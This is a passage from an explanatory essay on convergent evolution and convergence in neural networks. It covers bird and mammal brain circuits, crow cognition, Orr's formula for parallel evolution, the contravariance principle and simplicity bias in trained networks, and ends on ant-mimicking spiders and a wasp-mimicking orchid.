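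Researchers also disagree about where mammals' internal delays come from. Antje Brand and colleagues reported in 2002 that blocking inhibition in gerbils shifted the neurons' preferred time differences towards zero, and they proposed that precisely timed inhibition creates the delay. Tom Franken and colleagues recorded inside the neurons in 2015 and could not explain their results that way. They attributed the delay to how a neuron's own ion channels respond to the signals it has just received. Under either explanation, mammals and owls both detect coincidences but seem to create the necessary delays differently.

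### Bird and mammal brains

The same questions about homology apply to larger parts of the brain. The *pallium* is the upper part of the forebrain. In mammals, most of it is neocortex, a sheet with six layers of neurons, while in birds most of it consists of clusters of neurons without such layers. Yet sensory information passes through a similar circuit in both groups. One set of neurons receives signals from the thalamus, a relay deeper in the brain, and passes them to a second set, which combines information. A third set sends the result out of the pallium.

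The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 320 million years ago, and biologists have long argued over whether it already had this circuit. Corresponding neurons in the two groups use the same neurotransmitters, have similar electrical properties and express several of the same regulatory genes, which could indicate common descent. But some of the matching circuits develop in different parts of the embryo.

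In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025) compared how sensory circuits form in chicks, geckos and mice. To find out when neurons form, they injected chick embryos on different days with a chemical that dividing cells build into their DNA. This marked the neurons that formed at about the time of the injection.

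One of the two bird circuits lies in a large bulge called the *dorsal ventricular ridge*.

| | Mouse neocortex | Chick dorsal ventricular ridge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Receives signals from the thalamus | Layer 4 | Entopallium |
| Combines information | Layers 2 and 3 | Dorsal nidopallium |
| Sends signals out | Layers 5 and 6 | Arcopallium |
| Embryonic source of its excitatory neurons | Dorsal pallium | Ventral pallium |
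| Earliest neurons | Others, before those of layer 4 | Those that receive signals from the thalamus |
| Latest neurons | Combine information | Not part of the circuit |

The other bird circuit, in the hyperpallium, comes from the same embryonic region as the neocortex, but its neurons form in an order that matches neither order in the table. In geckos, neurons in the upper circuit form in the same order as in mouse neocortex, and those in the lower circuit form in the same order as in the chick's ridge.

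Measurements of gene activity in individual cells showed that inhibitory neurons, which release the transmitter GABA, were very similar in chicks and mice. Most excitatory neurons had diverged, even when they came from corresponding embryonic regions at corresponding times. Conserved cells can also be distributed differently. Inhibitory neurons that make the protein parvalbumin are spread through all the layers of the mammalian cortex, but in the chick's ridge they are almost all in areas that receive signals from the thalamus.

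Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that birds and mammals evolved the circuits separately. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), co-author Marco Grillo compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats. Those wings evolved separately, but from forelimbs inherited from a common ancestor. Birds and mammals likewise inherited a pallium and many of its inhibitory cell types, so even if the circuits are convergent, some of their components are homologous.

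The argument assumes that homologous neurons must share a developmental history, which is contested. The nematode vulva is homologous across species even though the signals that build it differ, so a different order of development does not by itself rule out common descent. Embryonic regions are stronger evidence because they appear to be deeply conserved. But *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* notes that biologists still disagree about how many regions the pallium has and how they correspond between vertebrates. The gecko's upper circuit could also mean that reptiles and mammals inherited part of a developmental programme that birds later changed.

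Two other studies from 2025 used different methods and found much the same division between inhibitory and excitatory neurons. Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, compared gene activity in chickens, mice and reptiles. Birds shared most inhibitory types with the other animals, while excitatory neurons had diverged outside the hippocampus. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* compared enhancers, stretches of regulatory DNA that help give each cell type its identity. The study's neural network learned which combinations of DNA sequences mark each type. Inhibitory and non-neuronal cells matched closely, and excitatory neurons matched to varying degrees.

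All three studies also found that excitatory neurons in the mesopallium, a region of the bird brain, resemble neurons in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex. Zaremba and colleagues propose that these cells are homologous. But Rueda-Alaña and colleagues do not think the mesopallium has a direct counterpart in the mouse's sensory circuit, because its neurons arise in a different embryonic region and reach their places by a different route.

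Zaremba and colleagues also found convergence inside the bird brain. Neurons in the hyperpallium and nidopallium come from different embryonic regions, but their gene activity becomes more alike late in development. Similar gene activity in adult neurons is therefore weak evidence of a shared origin, even within one animal. Similarities between species that persist from early development, or that extend to regulatory DNA, are harder to explain by similar function alone.

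### Crows and apes

Some birds with these differently built brains appear to be as clever as apes. In *The Mentality of Crows* (2004), Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton argued that apes and corvids, the family that includes crows, ravens and jays, had converged on similar mental abilities, including causal reasoning and planning, despite having very different brain structures. Both have large brains for their body size, live complicated social lives, and eat food that is hard to find or extract. Zaremba and colleagues also start from the premise that some birds rival non-human primates in intelligence.

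A small brain limits cognition less than its size suggests. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted neurons in 2016 and found that parrots and songbirds (which include corvids such as ravens) have on average about twice as many as primates with brains of the same mass. Simone Pika and colleagues gave eight young ravens tests adapted from a set designed for primates. They reported in 2020 that four-month-old ravens did about as well as adult chimpanzees and orangutans on tests of quantity, causality and social skills.

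These comparisons support convergence in what the animals can do, but they do not show that ravens and chimpanzees solve the problems in the same way, because a test score records only success. In a 2017 study of planning, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported that ravens chose a tool, kept it for 15 minutes and then used it to open a box of food, as apes had done in earlier tests. The ravens may have imagined a future need, but Johan Lind showed in 2018 that a simulated animal could match the ravens' and apes' results by simple associative learning. The simulated animal picked the tool without representing the future, because the tool had led to food before and so had become valuable in itself.

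Lind's simulation does not prove that ravens learn this way either. Suppose that A and B are two possible explanations for an animal's behaviour. After an observation, the odds between them are

P(A | result) / P(B | result) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(result | A) / P(result | B)]

If both explanations predict success 90% of the time, the last fraction is 1 and a success leaves the odds unchanged. If, in a modified task, A predicts failure 80% of the time and B only 20%, a single failure multiplies the odds of A over B by four.

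### Errors as evidence

In *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences* (2022), Alex Taylor, Amalia Bastos and colleagues argue that researchers should look for the errors, biases and limits that a particular process would produce, and rely less on whether an animal solves a problem. Disturbing the pyloric circuits similarly exposed differences that were not apparent in their normal rhythm.

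Birds' errors in string pulling changed how researchers interpreted the behaviour. Many birds can get meat hanging on a long string by pulling up a length, standing on it and pulling again. Each pull brings the meat visibly closer, which could be enough to keep a bird pulling, though researchers had credited birds with insight because some do this without training. In 2010, Taylor and colleagues made it harder for New Caledonian crows to see the meat as they pulled. Experienced crows made more errors, and inexperienced ones either failed or succeeded by trial and error. When a mirror showed them the meat, two inexperienced crows did as well as the experienced ones.

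Taylor, Brenna Knaebe and Russell Gray followed this in 2012 with a new string problem on a horizontal surface. People solved it, but no crow reliably chose the string attached to the food, and only one ever got the food. The crows' success on the ordinary task therefore seems to depend on watching the food approach, which an animal that planned its actions would not need to do.

Other errors make crows look less like simple learners. In a trap-tube test, an animal has to move food along a tube without letting it fall into a trap. Three of the six New Caledonian crows that Taylor and colleagues tested in 2009 learned to do this, and all three then solved an equivalent table problem that looked quite different. But they failed when the tube contained both a trap and an open hole. Gema Martin-Ordas and colleagues had found in 2008 that great apes could solve both the tube and table problems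 but showed no sign of transferring what they had learned from one to the other. This difference in transfer is a reason to doubt that crows and apes use the same process, but three successful crows are too few to settle the matter.

The closest matches come from simpler abilities, and from monkeys more than from apes. When crows and monkeys judge the number of dots in a display, their errors depend mainly on the ratio between the numbers, so telling 4 from 8 is about as easy as telling 2 from 4. In 2015, Helen Ditz and Andreas Nieder found neurons in the crow pallium that each respond most to a particular number of dots. As in monkeys, the neurons that prefer larger numbers are less selective, as expected if the brain represented numbers on a logarithmic scale.

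Working memory, which holds information for a few seconds, has a more unusual signature. Lukas Hahn and colleagues (2021) gave crows a task that researchers had developed for monkeys, in which the animal has to notice which of several coloured squares has changed. Crows, like monkeys, did worse as the number of squares on one side of the screen increased, but squares on the other side made little difference. Hahn and colleagues also recorded from a region of the crow brain that performs some of the functions of the monkey's prefrontal cortex. In both species, extra items weakened the neurons' responses in the way that a calculation called *divisive normalisation* predicts:

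Rᵢ = Dᵢ / (σ + ΣDⱼ)

Here Dᵢ is the input from item i, the sum is over all items, and σ is a constant. If σ and every input equal 1, a single item produces a response of ½, while three items produce ¼ each. Each additional item weakens the signals for the others, which limits how many the animal can remember.

This is among the strongest evidence that birds and primates converged in how they think, because the behaviour, its limits and the neurons' activity all match. But the match is in the calculation, which different circuits could carry out. Divisive normalisation also occurs in brain areas unrelated to memory, and even in the fruit fly's sense of smell. It may be so useful, or so easy for neurons to produce, that crows and monkeys would probably share it whether or not they resemble each other in planning or causal reasoning.

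## How the number of workable solutions affects convergence

Crows and monkeys may both use divisive normalisation because few other calculations would do the job, or because that one is easy for neurons to arrive at. If only a few mechanisms can do a job, anything that does it well must use one of them, whatever process produced it. If many would work but one is easy to find, we should expect it to recur only in systems that search for solutions in a similar way.

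The number of solutions varies between proteins, as the contrast between tetrodotoxin resistance and haemoglobin's oxygen affinity suggested.

### Orr's formula

Orr (2005), in *The Probability of Parallel Evolution*, calculated how the number of available mutations affects repetition. Suppose that two populations live in identical environments and start with the same DNA sequence, which can mutate in n different beneficial ways. The average probability that the same mutation takes over in both is

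P = 2 / (n + 1)

With three beneficial mutations, the probability of a match, P, is 2/4, or one half. With nine, it is 2/10, or one fifth. If every mutation were equally likely to take over, P would be 1/n, or one third for three mutations and one ninth for nine. Selection makes a match more likely because mutations with larger benefits spread more often.

If mutation i raises fitness by a proportion sᵢ, its chance of being the first to take over is about sᵢ / Σsⱼ. The probability that the same mutation takes over first in two populations is therefore Σ(sᵢ / Σsⱼ)². For three mutations with benefits in the ratio 11:5:2, a typical spacing under Orr's theory, this is (121 + 25 + 4) / 18², or 0.46. The probability depends on how uneven the benefits are, and its average over all sets of three under the theory is exactly one half.

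Das and Krug (2022) explain in *Unpredictable repeatability in molecular evolution* that such calculations assume beneficial mutations are rare enough that one takes over before the next appears, that they all occur at the same rate, and that each has a small effect on fitness. The formula covers only the first mutation to take over, so it does not give the chance that two populations follow the same sequence of several mutations.

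Orr's result also depends on very large benefits being extremely rare. Das and Krug examined the case where they are more common, with the probability of a benefit of size s falling only as 1/s^(1+α). If α is below 1, the average probability of a match approaches 1 − α as the number of beneficial mutations grows. With α = 0.5, two populations would match about half the time even if a million mutations could help them, because one or two of those mutations would nearly always account for most of their combined benefit.

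A test of this idea used 48 mutations that help *E. coli* resist the antibiotic cefotaxime. The *effective number* of mutations is 1/P, the number of equally likely mutations that would produce the same amount of repetition. At the lowest dose, this number was close to Orr's prediction of (n + 1)/2, but it fell as the dose rose because a few mutations became far more beneficial than the rest. Evolution can therefore become more repeatable even though many solutions still work. Its repeatability can also become harder to forecast, because P varies widely between sets of mutations drawn from the same distribution.

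Some mutations also recur much more often than others when viruses evolve in the laboratory. *Love the one you're with* reports 112 mutations across 68 replicate populations. One appeared in 53 populations and another in 27, but 103 appeared in four or fewer. Two populations picked at random would both have the most common mutation about 61% of the time. Someone who knew only the number of mutations would expect far less repetition, though some of the rare ones may not have been beneficial.

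### Several traits at once

Orr's formula applies to a list of separate mutations. Many traits instead depend on how active a whole set of genes is, and the workable combinations of activity levels can form a continuous range. Jiang, Pennell and Sallan (2026), in *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence*, modelled how a new organ or cell type might evolve in this way. A lineage reaches the best form when

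CX = z

where X lists the activity levels of its regulatory genes, z lists the trait values that selection favours, and C is a table of each regulator's effect on each trait. The effects simply add up because the model assumes that regulators multiply the output of other genes and that traits depend on the logarithm of that output.

Suppose two regulators with activity levels x₁ and x₂ control one trait, which is best when x₁ + x₂ = 4. One lineage starts at (3, 0) and another at (0, 3). Each is one unit short and reaches its nearest solution by raising both regulators by half a unit, so they end at (3.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 3.5). Both lineages now have the best trait value, but their regulator levels differ as much as before.

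Now suppose that selection also acts on a second trait, which is best when x₁ − x₂ = 2. Only (3, 1) satisfies both conditions, so the lineages must converge on it if they adapt fully. If a third regulator also contributes to the first trait, so that x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 4, there are many solutions again. Every point on the line between (3, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 2) works, including (2.5, 0.5, 1). A lineage at (3, 1, 0) can stay there, while one that starts at (3, 0, 1) is closer to (2.5, 0.5, 1).

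As in the lobster's stomach circuit, the number of workable solutions depends on the number of adjustable parts minus the number of independent conditions. A complicated trait that must meet many conditions may still have many solutions if the organism has even more regulators to build it with.

Jiang and colleagues simulated 20 lineages at a time, each with 50 regulators, and varied the number of traits under selection. Each mutation changed one regulator's activity, and mutations that raised fitness were more likely to spread.

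| Starting point | Can the regulators' effects (C) evolve? | Variation among lineages as selection acts on more traits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same for all lineages | No | Rises, then falls |
| Different for each lineage | No | Generally falls |
| Same for all lineages | Yes | Rises, then falls less |

Lineages that shared an ancestor stayed similar when selection acted on few traits, probably because they did not have to change much. Selection on more traits required larger changes, which gave the lineages more opportunity to diverge. With enough traits, the shrinking range of workable solutions outweighed this effect, and the lineages ended up closer to one another even though they had moved farther from their ancestor.

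The simulations with different starting points are a better test of whether a scarcity of workable solutions can cause convergence. Fitness at the end of a run was generally lower when selection acted on more traits, especially above 20, so many lineages had not fully adapted. Slow adaptation could explain why lineages with a shared starting point stayed similar. It can't explain why lineages that started out different also became more similar as the number of traits rose, because it would tend to keep them different.

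Convergence was weaker when C could evolve, even though each effect in the table mutated only one-fiftieth as often as each regulator's activity. Lineages could then build the same traits by changing what a regulator did as well as how active it was. They also reached higher fitness, so selection may favour changes in what regulators do when it acts on many traits. A similar change in a regulator's effects happened in *Heliconius* butterflies, where the genes that respond to *WntA* changed even within one species.

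### Deep homology from limited solutions

Jiang and colleagues' model offers a different explanation for deep homology. In their simulations, lineages evolved similar patterns of regulator activity without inheriting a precursor structure, because few patterns worked for a complex new organ. The usual explanation for *Pax6* is that separately evolved eyes inherited its use from simple light-sensing cells in a common ancestor, but Jiang and colleagues point out that such precursors can be hard to identify and may no longer exist in any living species.

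They interpret the selected traits as an organ's core function, such as forming an image, rather than its whole anatomy. Other parts can then differ because of ancestry. For example, many vertebrates have a ring of bone that supports the eye, but molluscs and arthropods cannot make one because they do not form bone. This interpretation fits the mix of similarities and differences among camera eyes.

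However, the simulated lineages all inherited the same 50 regulators, and in the main simulations each regulator always had the same effects. Animals that separated more than 500 million years ago have had time to change those effects, and such changes weaken the convergence. The model therefore shows that having few workable solutions could produce deep homology among animals with similar regulatory systems, but it does not show that this explains the shared use of *Pax6*. Ciliary and rhabdomeric photoreceptors in living animals are direct evidence that the common ancestor had light-sensing cells, but there is no comparable evidence that an eye could not develop under a different control gene.

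If separately evolved organs share regulators because few solutions work, they should share more of them when they have to meet more demands at once, even if their ancestors had no relevant precursor. If the sharing comes from precursors instead, it should depend mainly on what the common ancestor had.

### Gradient descent and the nearest solution

Neural networks can also carry differences from their starting points into their final solutions. The simplest case is to train x to satisfy the same equation, Cx = z, when there are more adjustable numbers than conditions. Let the loss be L = ½‖Cx − z‖², half the squared error. Gradient descent repeatedly makes the change

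x ← x − η Cᵀ(Cx − z)

where η is the step size and Cᵀ is C with its rows and columns exchanged. For x₁ + x₂ = 4, both numbers always change by the same amount. With η = 0.25, a start at (3, 0) leads to (3.25, 0.25), then (3.375, 0.375), and eventually (3.5, 0.5). A start at (0, 3) leads to (0.5, 3.5). These are the same nearest solutions that the two lineages reached.

The general proof takes only a few steps. Let v be any direction that does not affect the output, so that Cv = 0. The part of each update that points along v is proportional to v·Cᵀ(Cx − z) = (Cv)·(Cx − z) = 0. Training therefore never moves x in such a direction. Call the starting point x₀ and the final solution x\*. Any other solution x′ differs from x\* only in directions that do not affect the output, and these are at right angles to the path from x₀ to x\*. By Pythagoras's theorem,

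‖x′ − x₀‖² = ‖x\* − x₀‖² + ‖x′ − x\*‖²

so x′ is always farther from the start than x\* is. Gradient descent has found the nearest solution, provided that the steps are small enough for it to settle.

Two training runs can therefore match either because the conditions leave only one solution or because the runs started close together. For example, every run that starts at (0, 0) ends at (2, 2), although infinitely many other solutions would work equally well. The result applies only loosely to real networks, because they are not linear, and to evolution, because mutations are random and a lineage does not always take the shortest route.

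### Contravariance

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argue that the scarcity of solutions can explain why trained networks sometimes resemble brains. Their *contravariance principle* is that the set of solutions shrinks as a task becomes harder. Many different networks could tell two simple shapes apart on a plain background. Far fewer could sort photographs into a thousand categories, so two that succeed are more likely to work in similar ways. Cao and Yamins therefore advise neuroscientists to study demanding, natural tasks, because a simplified task may have many solutions unlike the brain's.

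Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B, so A cannot have more solutions than B. Many pairs of tasks cannot be ranked this way. For example, a system that recognises faces may be unable to navigate a maze, and vice versa. Cao and Yamins also accept that some tasks have several solutions and that a brain structure may be common only because evolution happened to find it first.

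The more serious difficulty is that fewer solutions may not be more similar. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) makes this point about motor control, where a few very different solutions can matter more than many nearly identical ones. In the two-regulator example, if x₁ + x₂ = 4 and neither number can be negative, the solutions lie on a line from (4, 0) to (0, 4). Two points picked at random from that line are on average about 1.9 units apart. If x₁ and x₂ must also differ by exactly 3, in either direction, only (3.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 3.5) remain. Two random picks from these, which may land on the same point, are on average about 2.1 units apart. The added condition makes the task harder and removes nearly all of its solutions, but it increases the average difference between them.

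Whether harder tasks produce more similar networks therefore has to be tested. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 recurrent networks on tasks that involved remembering signals, comparing them after a delay, generating waves and keeping track of a position. The units in a recurrent network feed back into one another, so activity carries over from one moment to the next. The simplest way to make a task harder was to add channels that the network had to handle at once. In the memory task, for instance, the number of separate signals to remember rose from 3 to 32.

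On harder tasks, networks trained from different random weights developed activity that changed over time in more similar ways. They also behaved more similarly on trials longer than those in training. But their weights differed more, even after Huang and colleagues reordered the units to find the best match. One likely reason is that harder tasks push the weights farther from their starting values. A measure that compared the geometry of the activity patterns but ignored timing did not follow the same trends. The experiment supports contravariance for how these networks' activity changes over time, but not for every level of their mechanism.

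### From a linear match to a match between units

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned the principle into theorems and concluded that "convergent evolution is probably inevitable" between artificial networks and brains. The theorems concern two kinds of match. In a *linear match*, the activity of each unit in network B equals a fixed weighted sum of the activities of network A's units, plus a constant. In a *unit-by-unit match*, each unit in A has its own partner in B that responds in the same way, apart from a possible change of scale.

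A linear match seems much weaker than a one-to-one match between units. Suppose network A has two units, with inputs a and b, and network B has two units, with inputs a + b and a − b. Each network's inputs are weighted sums of the other's, so the linear match is perfect, but no unit in A matches any single unit in B.

Most networks then pass each input through a nonlinear function. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, and it breaks the match in this example:

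| Inputs (a, b) | What A's units pass on | What B's units pass on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |

A's units output the same values in both cases but B's do not, so no formula can recover B's activity from A's. If the next layers of the two networks use these signals and still match linearly, the units cannot have been mixed in this way. Yamins and Nayebi proved that if two networks match linearly in two successive layers, their units in the earlier layer must match one by one, for every unit whose nonlinearity affects the next layer on the task's inputs.

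They measure a task's *hardness* by m, the smallest number of such units that a layer needs to solve the task to a given level of error. If a layer has d units, at least a fraction m/d of them must have partners in the other network. For a layer of 1,000 units, the theorem guarantees that at least 90% match if the task requires 900 units, but only 5% if it requires 50, though more may match for other reasons.

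That theorem assumes the linear matches. Yamins and Nayebi call their second result *zippering* because it starts from a linear match at the last layer compared and works backwards to show that the earlier layers match unit by unit as well. It requires both networks to be *minimal*, which means roughly that no unit in a layer is idle or redundant and that each unit's contribution is distinguishable from the others'. Without this requirement, a network could contain extra computations whose effects cancel out before the end.

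Even minimal networks can have exceptional weights for which zippering fails. Yamins and Nayebi proved that these weights have measure zero, so randomly chosen weights would almost certainly not be among them. But training does not choose weights at random, and it can reliably reach a point of measure zero. For example, the point (2, 2) has measure zero on the line x₁ + x₂ = 4, yet gradient descent from (0, 0) always reaches it. Yamins and Nayebi see no particular reason for training to favour the exceptional weights, but they leave the question open.

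Real networks never match perfectly, so the theorems also have approximate versions. In approximate zippering, a mismatch at the end can correspond to a larger one further back, growing by a factor of up to Lₗ at layer l. The guarantee depends on the product of all the Lₗ². If each factor were 2, ten layers could multiply the squared error by about a million, and the theorem would guarantee almost nothing unless the networks matched almost exactly at the end. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated these factors for real networks, where they could be much smaller or larger than 2.

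The results also cover transformers, the design behind current language models. The attention and feed-forward parts of each layer have units or components that should match between models, but the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output, should match only up to a linear transformation. A search for matching units in the residual stream could therefore fail even if two models work in much the same way.

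### Spare capacity and redundancy

Whether convergence is inevitable in practice depends largely on whether brains and large networks are close to minimal. Yamins and Nayebi argue that a network can have far more weights than it needs and still use most of the units in each layer. Language models keep improving as they get larger if developers also give them more data and computing power, which suggests that the extra units are useful. Yamins and Nayebi also speculate that evolution favours minimal brains because neurons use a lot of energy.

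But a unit can be useful without being necessary. Since m is the smallest number of units that would be enough, a network could use all 1,000 units in a layer even if m is only 300. The argument from larger models is stronger at the lowest loss that a model of a given size can reach, if no network with narrower layers could match that loss. At any higher loss, different solutions are possible.

Experimenters can test for spare capacity by removing parts of a trained network. In 2019, Paul Michel, Omer Levy and Graham Neubig removed many of the attention heads from trained transformers with little loss of performance, and some layers worked with a single head. *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space* (2026) reports that some of the links between patterns of activity in small recurrent networks with 64 units could also be removed with little effect, but which ones depended on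 the task and the individual network. These experiments don't show how close the networks' layers were to the theoretical minimum.

Brains have spare capacity too. People with Parkinson's disease usually notice movement problems only after losing a large share of the dopamine-producing neurons in one part of the midbrain. The genes that build the vulva in the nematode *Pristionchus* are similarly redundant.

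A network with spare capacity can produce the same output from very different internal activity. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derived every solution for linear networks with two layers of weights. In the simplest such network, the output for input x is w₂w₁x. If the task requires w₁w₂ = 4, the weights (w₁, w₂) can be (1, 4), (2, 2) or (4, 1), but the middle unit is four times as active in the last network as in the first. With more units, the middle layer can represent the inputs in almost any arrangement, and Braun and colleagues found a solution in which the representations formed the outline of an elephant.

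They also trained a nonlinear network with 1,024 middle units to recognise handwritten digits, then made its activity resemble a picture of two elephants without changing its answer to any training image. In other tests they added units that had no effect on the output, or duplicated units and halved the strength of each copy's output. These additions and duplications left the network's function unchanged but could greatly alter its representational similarity to other networks.

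Braun and colleagues then asked which pressures would rule out such padding. They found that resistance to noise in the weights did, while good performance on new data and resistance to noise in the input did not. Suppose that w₁ and w₂ each vary randomly with a small variance σ². For an input of 1, the output's variance is then about σ²(w₁² + w₂²), which is 17σ² for the weights (1, 4) but only 8σ² for (2, 2). In larger linear networks, the solutions that best resist this noise all have the same representational similarities between inputs, and these depend only on the task and the data. Synapses are noisy, so brains may face this pressure. Many training methods also penalise large weights, which has a related effect.

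In the digit-recognition networks, most kinds of padding also made performance more sensitive to noisy weights. Noise affected networks padded with duplicated units less than those with other padding, because averaging over the copies cancelled some of it. A noisy brain might therefore still benefit from some redundancy. Exact copies barely complicate a unit-by-unit match, since a set of copies can be counted as one unit, but they affect measures of representational similarity that weight every unit equally.

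Convergence also depends on the level of description. Yamins and Nayebi's theorems are about matches in activity, so they are compatible with cases like the lobster's stomach circuit, in which very different synapse strengths can produce the same rhythm. On harder tasks, Huang and colleagues' networks had more similar dynamics but less similar weights.

The theorems give strong reason to expect convergence in networks that meet their conditions, and they show what researchers would need to measure in other networks. They do not yet show that brains and artificial networks must converge, because nobody has established that either is close enough to minimal. Small networks trained on simple tasks can differ internally. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks with adaptive time constants* (2026), networks trained on the same task with the same loss function learned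 to switch between rhythms through different internal structures.

Huang and colleagues found that larger networks varied less from one training run to the next, in both their activity and their weights, even though larger networks have more possible solutions. This is hard to explain by the number of solutions, so training must have been selecting some solutions over others.

### What the search finds first

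Evolution and training reach some workable solutions more often than others. Suppose that 1,000 combinations of settings solve a problem, of which 990 produce mechanism A and 10 produce mechanism B. If two searches each pick a combination at random, they have a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the same one, but they will arrive at the same mechanism 98% of the time (0.99² + 0.01²). The mechanism is therefore highly predictable, even though B works just as well as A.

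Uneven mutation rates have this kind of effect in biology. *Distribution of mutation rates challenges evolutionary predictability* gives a formula for cases in which the rates follow a log-normal distribution, which has many low values and a few very high ones. The probability that two populations repeat the same change is

P = exp(σ²) / n

where n is the number of possible changes, assumed to be large, and σ measures how much the rates vary. If every rate is the same, σ is 0 and P is 1/n. With σ = 2, P is about 55 times as high. For 1,000 possible changes, that raises it from 0.1% to about 5.5%, without any change in which mutations are beneficial.

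The way genes produce traits also biases which traits evolve. Many different DNA or RNA sequences can produce the same structure, and some structures can be produced by vastly more sequences than others. In 2014, Steffen Schaper and Ard Louis simulated the evolution of RNA molecules, which fold into shapes that depend on their sequence. Populations often settled on a shape that many sequences produce, even when a rarer shape would have been fitter, because mutation had not yet produced the rarer one for selection to favor.

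The common structures also tend to be simple, a pattern called *simplicity bias*. In 2018, Kamaludin Dingle, Chico Camargo and Louis proposed an upper limit on how often a randomly chosen input, such as a gene sequence, produces a given output:

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) − b)

Here K(x) is roughly the length of the shortest description of output x, and a and b depend on the system. If a is 1, an output that takes ten more bits to describe has a maximum probability about 1,000 times lower. Some simple outputs are also rare, which the formula allows because it sets only a maximum. A rough explanation for why simple outputs tend to be more common is that a simple structure needs fewer instructions, so more of the sequence can vary without affecting it.

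Iain Johnston, Dingle and colleagues showed in 2022 that when many solutions are equally good, evolution can strongly favour simple ones. They simulated tiles that stick together, as the parts of a protein complex do, and rewarded any shape made of exactly 16 tiles. About 13 million shapes meet that condition. Few of them are highly symmetrical, but those evolved far more often than they would have if every shape were equally likely. Symmetrical shapes reuse the same few kinds of contact, so they need less genetic information. They also found a bias towards simple outcomes in RNA shapes and in a model of gene regulation.

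Artificial networks have a similar bias before any training. Seven yes-or-no inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions that give a yes-or-no answer for each combination. In 2019, Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis gave random weights to small networks with seven inputs and found that they produced simple functions far more often than complex ones. Chris Mingard and colleagues later compared random sampling with ordinary training and found that, among functions that fitted the training data, the ones random weights produced most often were generally also the ones training found most often.

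Those studies measured how simple a network's function was, but training can also favour simpler mechanisms for the same function. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2025) tested whether networks converge on one mechanism because no other would work. In one task, a network received two noisy signals and had to keep a running total of whichever one a cue selected. Qian and Pehlevan trained ten networks at each of four scales of starting weights, and all of them found essentially the same solution. Each network stored the total as a position along a line of nearly steady activity states, with a separate line for each cue.

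They then trained a new network on the same task but added a penalty if its activity could predict that of an ordinary network through a linear match. The direction of prediction mattered because, if they had penalised only how well the ordinary network predicted the new one, the new one could have kept the usual mechanism and avoided the penalty by adding irrelevant activity. With the penalty, the network solved the task through oscillations and no longer stored the total along a line of steady states. Repeating the procedure produced further solutions, and it also produced alternatives on two other tasks. Some of these did better than the usual solution under difficult conditions that were absent from training.

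The 40 ordinary networks converged because of a bias in how they learned, though their convergence would have looked like good evidence that the task allowed only one mechanism. A brain need not have the same bias. Networks trained on simple memory tasks usually hold information in steady activity, whereas recordings from animals show that the activity behind a memory can keep changing while the animal remembers.

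## When selection rewards resemblance

Sharks and dolphins look alike because a streamlined body reduces drag, and neither gains anything from resembling the other. In mimicry, however, selection favours the resemblance itself, because a *mimic* does better when an observer mistakes it for something else.

In *Batesian mimicry*, which the naturalist Henry Walter Bates described in 1862, a harmless species resembles a dangerous or foul-tasting one. The mimic gets protection without being toxic, unlike toxic butterflies that share a warning pattern. Other mimics, including some orchids, use a false signal to attract animals. In all these cases, selection for resemblance acts through an observer's senses, so only what the observer can detect has to match.

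### A spider that passes for an ant

Many predators prefer spiders to ants, which can bite, sting and summon their nest-mates. Jumping spiders have evolved to resemble ants about a dozen times, although the two lineages separated more than 500 million years ago. A typical jumping spider is stocky, with eight legs and a body in two parts, while an ant has six legs, two antennae and a narrow body in three parts. The spider also lacks the muscles that ants use to straighten their main leg joints, and extends its legs with fluid pressure instead.

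Biologists often suggested that ant-mimicking spiders walk on six legs and hold up the front pair like antennae. Shamble, Hoy and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Walking like an ant* by filming the spider *Myrmarachne formicaria* at 1,000 or more frames per second. The spider used all eight legs in all 58 forward steps they observed, as other jumping spiders do. It raised its forelegs only when it stopped, usually for about a tenth of a second.

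A predator with slow vision might miss such short stops. Ordinary jumping spiders stand still about 55% of the time, and ants only 5 to 10%. The mimic appears still 22% of the time to an observer that can detect stops of 50 milliseconds, but only 9% to one that can't detect stops shorter than 100 milliseconds. To a toad or another jumping spider, the mimic probably seems to keep moving as an ant does. Some birds may see fast enough to notice the difference.

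The mimic also walks in regular curves, like an ant on a scent trail. The ant curves because it crosses the trail until the scent fades, then turns back. The spider walks the same kind of path even on a clean surface, where an ant would wander in large loops. Ordinary jumping spiders also weave slightly, so selection may have exaggerated an existing habit.

Shamble and colleagues then showed 12 predatory jumping spiders animations of the ant, the mimic and an ordinary spider. The predators attacked the ordinary spider three times as often as the mimic and 4.5 times as often as the ant. The difference between mimic and ant was not significant, though a test with 12 predators could easily miss a small one. The predators may also have taken the mimic's raised forelegs for a jumping spider's threat display. In that case, the mimic was protected without looking like an ant to them.

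### An orchid that smells like a wasp

The Australian orchid *Chiloglottis trapeziformis* relies on male wasps, which pollinate its flowers by trying to mate with them. The female wasp has no wings and spends most of her adult life underground. When she is ready to mate, she climbs up and releases a pheromone, and males usually arrive within seconds.

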